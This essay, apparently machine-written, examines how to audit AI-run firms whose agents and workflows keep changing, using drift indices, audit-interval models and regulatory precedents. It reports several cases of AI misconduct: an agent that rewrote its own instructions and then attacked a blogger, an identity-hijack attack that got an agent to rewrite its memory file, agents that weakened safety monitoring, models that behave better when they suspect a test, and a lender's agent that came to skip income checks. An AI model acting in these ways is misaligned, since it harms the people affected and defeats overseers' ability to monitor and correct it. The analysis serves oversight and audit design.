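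The file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator could not say when either had appeared or changed. The operator had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, switched it between models from several providers, and connected it early on to Moltbook, the social network for agents.

The blogger put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed the attack, and 5% that a person had posed as an agent. If the agent had acted without direction, he could not tell whether the operator had written a combative file or the agent had made the file combative through its own edits. The spelling mistakes suggested a human author, as did an instruction to tell the user about any change, since an obedient agent would have reported its edits. Other lines read as if a language model had written them. He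 thought it most likely that the operator had written some lines and the agent others. A dated history of the file could have resolved much of this uncertainty.

An agent called Hazel reported comparing versions of its file. According to Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month*, Hazel found 14 edits in 30 days, two of them made by its owner. Hazel posted on Moltbook that one line expressed a rule it could not recall its owner giving. M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), a case report on the same agent, counts 23 edits in four weeks and classes 17% of them, or about four, as directed by the owner.

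The two accounts may cover different periods, but both rest on what the agent reported about itself. M-CARE also reports that Hazel attributed 48% of the edits to upvotes, because it had tried out personality traits and kept the popular ones. If that is accurate, the audience's approval played the same role as the score in a workflow search, although no one had chosen it for that purpose. An agent's explanation of its own past edits is weak evidence, however, because the agent may have composed a plausible story afterwards.

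Researchers' logs are more reliable evidence. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) followed three agents on the chat service Discord for 22 days and recorded 707 edits to their text files, about 11 per agent per day. Most of these files were documents such as essays, daily logs and task lists, not standing instructions. The agents wrote to their main memory files, which carried their identities from one session to the next, 71 times, or about once per agent per day.

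On February 11, in what the researchers call an identity hijack, an attacker got an agent named Ash to rewrite its memory file under the name "Amber". The baseline for comparison was the file from February 4. A second rewrite ten minutes later kept both the new name and the attacker's content. The agent went back to being Ash in a separate session, but the log contains no rewrite of the memory file there, so even a detailed record of edits may not explain a recovery.

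A single case, such as the agent's attack on the blogger who rejected its code, proves that a failure can happen. It can't show how often, because nobody knows how many agents edited their own files without incident, and people write about the striking cases. Ten attacks would be a rate of 1% among 1,000 such agents, but 0.01% among 100,000. The case also doesn't show whether self-editing led to the attack. To learn that, someone would have to run many copies of the agent, half of them with the file locked against editing, and reject the code from all of them. The same limits apply to OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

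### A check that lapsed after small changes

The field case closest to the pharmacy is a lender's agent that supported high-risk credit decisions. Live in the Future retells a consultant's account of it, which CIO published in July 2026. At launch, the agent reliably verified an applicant's income before making a recommendation. The company then adjusted prompts for efficiency, added a tool for unusual cases, upgraded the model and changed how the system retried failed steps. Later, the agent was skipping the income check in roughly 20% to 30% of cases.

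No single run had produced an obviously wrong result, and someone noticed the missing income checks only after comparing behavior across many runs. But a reviewer who looked specifically for the income check in ten random cases would have had at least an 89% chance of finding one without it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Reviewers who read only the agent's recommendations could easily miss the problem, because a recommendation can look sound even if nobody has verified the income.

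People made the changes in this case too, and the consultant who described it does not identify which change, or combination of changes, did the damage. The company could test this by rerunning old applications with the changes reversed one at a time and then in combination. The evidence is one consultant's description of an unnamed client. But lapses like this are probably underreported, because companies are unlikely to report failures they have not noticed, and in this case, the consultant wrote, "Nothing failed and there was no incident".

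## Auditing an organization that keeps changing

An audit compares an organization's conduct with a reference at a particular time, and in an AI-run firm its findings can go out of date on the day the auditor signs them. An auditor who examined the lender's agent at launch could have correctly reported that it reliably verified applicants' income. That report would have stayed on file while people changed the prompts, tools and model it described.

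### Why a snapshot goes out of date

A simple model shows how much the interval between audits matters. Suppose breaches of a commitment occur at random, at an average rate of r per day. An auditor inspects the firm every T days and finds every breach, and the firm immediately repairs them all.

1. The probability that no breach has occurred t days after an audit is e^(−rt), so the firm is in breach at that moment with probability 1 − e^(−rt).
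2. Adding up this probability over the whole interval gives the expected number of days in breach: ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r.
3. Dividing by T gives the expected share of time in breach:

1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

A firm that makes ten changes a day, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking a safeguard, has about a 1% chance of breaking one on any given day (r = 0.01). It spends about 0.5% of its time in breach with daily audits, 14% with monthly audits and 73% with yearly audits.

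The result depends only on rT, the average number of breaches that would occur between audits. A human firm that makes one change a year, with a 5% risk of a breach, has r ≈ 0.00014 per day, so a yearly audit leaves it in breach 2.5% of the time. To do as well, the AI-run firm would need an audit every five days, or once every 50 changes. For firms like this, it makes more sense to schedule audits by the number of changes than by the calendar.

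Regular audits also let a firm prepare, because it knows the date. If the auditor instead comes at completely random times, every T days on average, the firm is in breach for a share rT/(1 + rT) of the time. For monthly audits of the AI-run firm, this raises the share from 14% to 23%, because some of the gaps between visits are long. Auditing on one random day in each month would keep some of the surprise, with less time in breach than under completely random audits.

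### When an audit can miss a breach

Now suppose each audit finds an existing breach with probability d. Let p be the probability that the firm is still in breach just after an audit. Just before the next one, the probability of a breach is 1 − (1 − p)e^(−rT), and the auditor misses a fraction 1 − d of these, so

p = (1 − d)(1 − (1 − p)e^(−rT))

Solving for p and averaging over the interval as before gives the share of time in breach:

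1 − d(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT(1 − (1 − d)e^(−rT)))

| Time between audits (r = 0.01) | Finds every breach | Finds half | Finds one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| 30 days | 14% | 31% | 74% |
| 365 days | 73% | 86% | 97% |

A daily audit that catches one breach in ten finds breaches sooner, on average, than a perfect monthly audit, provided each audit has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. An auditor who only counts signatures at the pharmacy would never notice that the filler and checker roles had merged, however often they came.

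Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a gap of this kind. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which an AI agent had helped to select, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It found three incidents. The selection had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, so repeating the search on the same selection would not have found it. Staff found the missing set while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts with an automatic filter, which passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

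### What an auditor can track

An auditor can track a firm's structure, its procedure for making changes, its protected rules, or its behavior on fixed tests. The pharmacy's merger looks different depending on which of these the auditor tracks.

| What the auditor tracks | What the merger looks like | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One agent now holds the roles of filler and checker | A model update that gives two separate agents the same blind spots |
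| Change procedure | The optimizer adopted the merger after a test on 200 orders | A harmful change that went through every required step |
| Protected rules | The founding rule has not changed | A rule that survives only on paper |
| Behavior on fixed tests | The pharmacy catches about 2 of 20 planted misreadings instead of 18 | Any harm that no test covers |

Tracking the firm's structure would reveal the merger, but at ten changes a day, a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 300 hours a year. Software could instead compare the firm's files after every change and report only certain patterns, such as one agent holding two roles that must stay separate, but someone would have to specify those patterns beforehand.

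Auditors should need to check a firm's change procedure less often than its structure, because the procedure normally changes less often. An auditor who examined the pharmacy's procedure could have seen that 200 past orders are too few to reveal a rise in wrong packages. That finding would apply to every later proposal as well as to the merger. But a firm can follow its procedure and still go wrong, as NASA did when it formally accepted damage to the shuttle's seals.

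Protected rules are the easiest to track, because a program can check many times a day that nobody has edited their text. The pharmacy would still pass this check after the merger, because the mismatch was between the rule and the dispatch software's test for a signature.

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* proposes a format that would make such a mismatch easier to see. It stores each rule separately, links it to its source, and separates when the rule applies, what it requires and why it exists. The pharmacy's entry could state that the second check exists to catch misreadings by having another agent read the prescription afresh. An auditor who compared the software with the entry would see that a signature from the merged agent does not achieve this purpose. However, the proposed memory only gives agents context and does not enforce the rules.

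Behavioral tests measure the safeguard most directly. An auditor might plant 20 misread prescriptions and require the pharmacy to catch at least 14. A pharmacy that catches 90% of misreadings would fail by bad luck about once in 400 tests, and one that catches 10% would almost never pass. Good results are harder to interpret if models suspect a test, because they may then behave better than they do in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. The auditor could plant the misreadings among live orders and intercept the packages before dispatch.

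If the optimizer sees the results of a fixed test, it may keep workflows that handle the planted cases well but do worse on others. The auditor could keep some cases unchanged so results remain comparable, replace others regularly, and hide both sets from the optimizer.

These methods suit different schedules. Software can check rules and structure after every change, and the behavioral test can run when a change affects how prescriptions are read or checked. A person can review the change procedure every few months and whenever the firm revises it.

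### What two drift indices measure

A single number for drift would save the auditor much of this work. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents. It combines twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group of measures | Weight | What the three measures track |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.30 | Similar answers to similar inputs, similar reasoning, and confidence that matches accuracy |
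| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools agents choose, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement among agents, messages needed per handover, and whether agents keep to their kinds of task |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | Length of output, new kinds of error, and how often people intervene |

The index is the weighted sum of the four group averages. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the system raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

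The pharmacy's merger could easily fail to set off this alarm. Keeping to assigned tasks is only one of the index's twelve measures, with a weight of 0.25/3, so even a fall from 1 to 0 on that measure would lower a perfect index only to 0.92. Other measures might improve, because the merged agent cannot disagree with itself and needs no messages to hand over an order. An authorized improvement could also set off the alarm. If it lowered the scores for reasoning, tool choice, tool order and role from 1 to 0.2, the index would fall to 0.72.

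Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows, modeled on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and workflows that had drifted succeeded in 51% of tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones. Because these figures follow from how Rath built the simulation, they cannot be used to estimate how often the alarm would catch real harm or how often it would be false. The most effective single remedy in the simulation was showing agents examples from the baseline period, which reduced drift by 70%. In a real firm, this could also reverse changes that the owner had approved.

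*SAHOO* uses a Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's current answers with its original ones:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × format + 0.12 × vocabulary

To measure change in meaning, a program turns each answer into a list of numbers and calculates the distance between the lists. Distribution covers how far the recent answers as a group have moved from the baseline. Format covers features such as length and the use of lists, and vocabulary covers how often each word occurs. An index above 0.44 stops the process. The comparison is always with the original answers, so small shifts add up and do not go unnoticed.

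In the test, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds.

| Kind of task | Average index | Violations of set constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.354 | 170 |

The average index stayed well below the alarm level for all three kinds of task, although the model broke constraints 170 times on the truthfulness questions, including 91 times when it made something up. The average was only 0.034 higher for truthfulness than for programming, while scores within each kind of task typically varied by about 0.12. Checking each constraint separately found the violations that the index did not reflect.

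The paper's figures also conflict. The share of tasks that settled on a stable answer is 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and the calibration set is given as both 6 and 18 tasks. The test had no comparison run without the safeguards, so it does not show that they reduced drift.

Both indices mainly measure difference, which is a poor guide to harm. A label that reads "5 mg" instead of "0.5 mg" is almost identical in wording and format but could injure a patient. Translating every customer letter into Spanish changes nearly all the words and may do no harm. An auditor also can't tell from behavior alone whether someone with authority approved a change. A sudden movement in an index is a reason to investigate, but harmful changes can also happen while the index stays steady.

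### A record for every change

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) sets out what an organization of people and agents would have to record for others to judge its changes. The record begins with a declared boundary, which sorts everything about the organization into working arrangements, the procedure for improving them, and matters that stay fixed. The boundary also specifies who may edit what, how long to observe a change, and what counts as success.

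Wang's example is a software team that reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Assigning one request to a reviewer is ordinary work. Replacing the rule that assigns reviewers changes a working arrangement, and replacing the method for judging such rules revises the improvement procedure. The team might let a maintainer change assignments but reserve changes to auditing for a review board.

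Each proposed change comes with a contract, a structured record that links the change to its evidence and terms. The contract for the pharmacy's merger might read as follows.

| Field | Entry for the merger |
|---|---|
| Target and proposer | Order routing and the checker's role, proposed by the optimizer |
| Version to be changed | Workflow 412 |
| Change | One agent fills and checks each order |
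| Evidence and its source | Results on 200 past orders |
| Comparison | Separate filler and checker, on all prescriptions, by cost, speed and wrong packages |
| Costs | Testing and switching |
| Period of observation | 30 days |
| Terms for keeping or undoing it | Restore version 412 if the pharmacy catches fewer than 80% of planted misreadings |

Wang also wrote a checker, a program that decides whether a change may go ahead. It tests whether the proposer has the right to edit the target, whether the version is current, whether the evidence was available to the proposer at the time, and whether the change is within budget. In trials on constructed examples, the checker accepted a valid record and a valid change. It rejected five faulty versions of the change and a record that relied on hidden information. It also let a release owner edit the assignment of work but not the audit rule.

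The checker tests whether a change is admissible, not whether it is a good idea. It would stop the merger if the boundary reserved the checker's role for the owner and the contract listed that role as a target. But the merger might pass if the optimizer described it as only a routing change. To prevent this, the pharmacy would need software that uses the edited files to determine which parts a change affects, instead of relying on the proposer's description.

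Ordinary records do not contain all this information. Wang took three accepted pull requests from Flask, a widely used tool for building websites, and tried to fit their public records into the format. Wang recovered four versions of code and 56 events: 8 reviews, 42 automatic checks, and 6 openings and merges. Wang could not determine from the records who had the authority to approve what at the time, what each reviewer had read, how much effort the work took, which version of the team's rules was in force, or whether AI had been involved. Three requests are too few to show how common these gaps are. An AI-run firm could avoid several of these gaps, since it can log the exact text each agent receives.

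Even a complete record of decisions can hide whether a check is independent. Suppose a filler and a checker each misjudge 10% of orders when working alone. Let ρ be the probability that they share one draw of luck, so that both err or neither does, and η the probability that the checker simply copies the filler. Then they disagree with probability

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − ρ)(1 − η)

Fully independent agents disagree on 18% of orders. They disagree on 3.6% if ρ is 0.8 and η is 0, or if ρ is 0 and η is 0.8, so the records look the same whether the checker is copying or the agents share errors. Making the checker commit to an answer before seeing the filler's returns disagreement to 18% if the checker was copying. If the agents share errors, disagreement stays at 3.6%, and the pharmacy would need a different model or a different source of information instead.

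When reviewers copy other agents' judgments, a review can look more reliable while becoming less accurate. In Wang's simulation of one agent that proposes a decision and three that review it, raising the copying probability from 0 to 0.8 increased unanimous agreement from 69% to 91%. The share of majority decisions that were wrong also rose, from 3.5% to 9.6%, and the share of wrong proposals that reviewers unanimously approved rose from 10% to 60%.

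The choice of cases to audit can also mislead. In another of Wang's examples, a new workflow lowers the error rate from 20% to 10% on flagged cases, which make up half of the work. On the other half, the error rate might fall to 10% or rise to 50%. An auditor who looks only at flagged cases can't tell whether the overall error rate is 10% or 30%.

### How long audit evidence stays valid

Wang's main simulation tests how much old evidence an organization should keep. In each of 48 rounds, an organization gets a limited number of checked results to compare three workflows, then chooses one for 4,096 tasks. The "broad" workflow has an error rate of 16%. The "specialized" workflow's error rate is 8% on half the tasks and 46% on the rest, or 27% on average. In one version of the simulation, nothing changes. In another, the specialized workflow improves to 8% on all tasks from round 25 and becomes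 the best choice.

The table gives the average value per task after subtracting the cost of errors and checking. All three rows use the same balanced sampling method. The columns describe different conditions, so comparisons make sense only within a column.

| Evidence kept | Stable conditions | Reversal at round 25 | Last eight rounds after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 0.452 | 0.583 | 0.712 |
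| Current round and previous eight | 0.479 | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| Everything | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.483 |

In stable conditions, keeping everything helps because a larger sample makes it easier to identify the best workflow. After the reversal, the same evidence holds the organization back. The average error rates explain most of the delay. By round 25, the organization has 24 rounds of evidence that the specialized workflow fails 27% of the time. If each round counts equally, its estimated error rate after n further rounds is

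(24 × 27% + n × 8%) / (24 + n)

This falls below the broad workflow's 16% only when n exceeds 33, but the simulation has 24 rounds left. An organization that keeps eight earlier rounds needs about six rounds to switch.

This means that a past finding stays useful to an auditor as long as the parts of the firm it depended on stay the same, so it should not expire on a fixed date. The pharmacy's 90% catch rate depends on the model, the checker's prompt, its memory and the routing of orders, but probably not on the advertising agent's prompt. The auditor could attach a list of such parts to each finding and retest when any of them changes. Unlike the simulated organization, the auditor can often see from the change log when old evidence stopped applying. But the log would not show unannounced model updates, so even findings whose parts seem unchanged need an occasional retest.

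An auditor who cannot tell which changes matter can estimate roughly when a finding will go out of date. If each change has a 0.1% chance of breaking a safeguard, confidence that a safeguard that worked at the time of the audit still works falls below 95% after 52 changes, or just over five days at ten changes a day. Older findings are still worth keeping because they help establish when a safeguard failed and which earlier version to restore.

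Wang's simulation also suggests that firms can overestimate the benefit of revising their own audit methods. With eight earlier rounds of evidence and a reversal at round 25, an organization that periodically reconsidered its sampling method gained 0.0061 per task over one that kept the balanced method. When the second organization received the same extra test results, the advantage shrank to 0.0019, which could be chance. Most of the apparent gain came from the extra evidence rather than the change in method. Before crediting a new review method with better results, a firm should test the old method with the same data.

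### Existing rules for changing systems

Regulators in other fields already deal with organizations and products that change after approval. The closest precedent for restructuring is licence condition 36, a standard condition of nuclear site licences in the United Kingdom. It requires the operator to control any change to its organizational structure or resources that may affect safety. The operator must classify changes by their importance for safety and document why each one is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs the regulator's consent to resume it. Such a rule would have required a written safety justification before anyone abolished a post like the RAF's Chief Engineer.

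The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for planned changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the specific changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, but changes outside the plan may need one. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

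The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented beforehand do not count. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

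None of these rules was written for a firm run by agents. The American and European rules cover particular products, so merging two roles in a pharmacy might fall outside both. The nuclear rule covers organizational structure, but it depends on people having time to document and review each change.

Together they still suggest a workable arrangement. The pharmacy's owner could approve a plan that lets the optimizer reword customer messages and reorder warehouse tasks if each change passes specified tests. Any change to who reads or checks a prescription would need the owner's approval. The owner could also require regular comparisons between the current structure and a dated record of an earlier one, to keep small permitted changes from adding up to a large one.

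### What an outside reviewer needs to see

Recent reviews of an AI developer show how much an auditor's conclusions depend on access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behavior. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

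The reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could judge the company's argument but had little way to find out what the report left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication. Still, readers have to trust that Anthropic would also have let a harsher review appear.

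Anthropic announced much wider access for the AI safety evaluator METR on October 15, 2026. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement raises questions about independence. Working inside a company lets auditors see more, but it makes them more dependent on the company's goodwill.

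The evaluators had greater access, but the public still could not see everything they saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it said the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

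The reviews also show how long an audit takes. They cover Anthropic's models as of July 15, and the earliest appeared on October 20, 97 days later. By then, a firm making ten changes a day would have made 970, and by the same survival calculation a safeguard would have a 38% chance of still being intact.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI this way and stated the exact window it covered, February 16 to March 16. Both practices suit an AI-run firm, because it can change completely without releasing anything and its customers need to know which version an auditor examined.

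An auditor of the pharmacy would need a change log that the firm cannot edit, the instructions and messages that agents actually received, the version of each model, and a copy of the firm on which to run tests. They would also need records of unpublished failures. Patients' records are private and the firm's prompts may be trade secrets, so the auditor could inspect this material on the firm's own systems and use invented prescriptions for the tests. The published findings could leave out the prompts but should state what the auditor withheld and whether the conclusions depend on it.

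### The cost of auditing and approval

Frequent audits cost money, and so do undetected breaches. If audits are frequent enough to keep rT small, the firm spends about rT/2 of its time in breach. Let A be the cost of an audit and B the cost of each day in breach. The average daily cost is then

A/T + B × rT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2A / (rB))

Suppose an audit costs $200 and a day in breach costs $1,000. With r = 0.01, the AI-run pharmacy should hold an audit about every six days. A human-run pharmacy that makes one change a year, with a 5% risk of breach, should hold one about every 54 days. The AI-run pharmacy has breaches about 73 times as often but needs audits only about 8.5 times as often, because the best audit frequency grows with the square root of the breach rate.

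In a smaller model in Wang's paper, more auditing can reduce what an organization earns. The model assumes that an audit costs 0.2 units, an error costs 3, and audits cannot repair work already delivered. In stable conditions, an organization that already used the best workflow earned 0.880 per task without audits and 0.858 when it audited 10% of its work. When conditions shifted slowly, an organization that audited more whenever it was uncertain did better than one that always audited 10%.

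Confidence can lead an organization to audit too little. One version of the model estimated the value of each further audit before deciding whether to run it. When it started with a strong assumption that errors were rare and conditions then changed, it earned 0.567 per task, compared with 0.647 for the fixed 10% rule. A firm that lets its own agents decide how much auditing is worthwhile could make the same mistake. The model also assigns the same loss to every error, whereas a pharmacy's worst errors may do harm that far outweighs the value of the medicine.

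A more basic objection is that strict approval removes the main benefit of an AI-run firm, its ability to adapt quickly. An arithmetic example from Wang shows how. A team that can draft four pieces of work a day, review five and integrate nine completes four. Doubling its drafting capacity raises output only to five, because review becomes the bottleneck. If the pharmacy's optimizer proposes ten changes a day and the owner can study two, requiring approval for everything would block at least eight. The owner might also start approving proposals unread. Adding reviewer agents is not a reliable solution, because such agents readily approved their colleagues' work in experiments.

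Excessive caution also does harm. The simulated firm validated plans for fifty years without building a product. Caution can also delay safety fixes, such as correcting a label that confuses patients.

The objection is strong against requiring approval for every change, but much weaker against requiring it only for the few that affect a safeguard. If one proposal in ten affects a safeguard, the owner can study that one while the other nine proceed after automatic tests. The firm could also let agents restore an approved safeguard at once and report it afterwards, but require approval to weaken or remove one.

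This arrangement depends on sorting the proposals correctly, and some changes, such as the merger, look routine. The owner could use the remaining time to study one randomly chosen change each day from those labeled routine. If 1% of those changes affect a safeguard, the owner has a 26% chance of finding at least one within a month and a 97% chance within a year. Daily sampling can reveal that the sorting is faulty, but it is too slow to replace direct tests of the safeguard.
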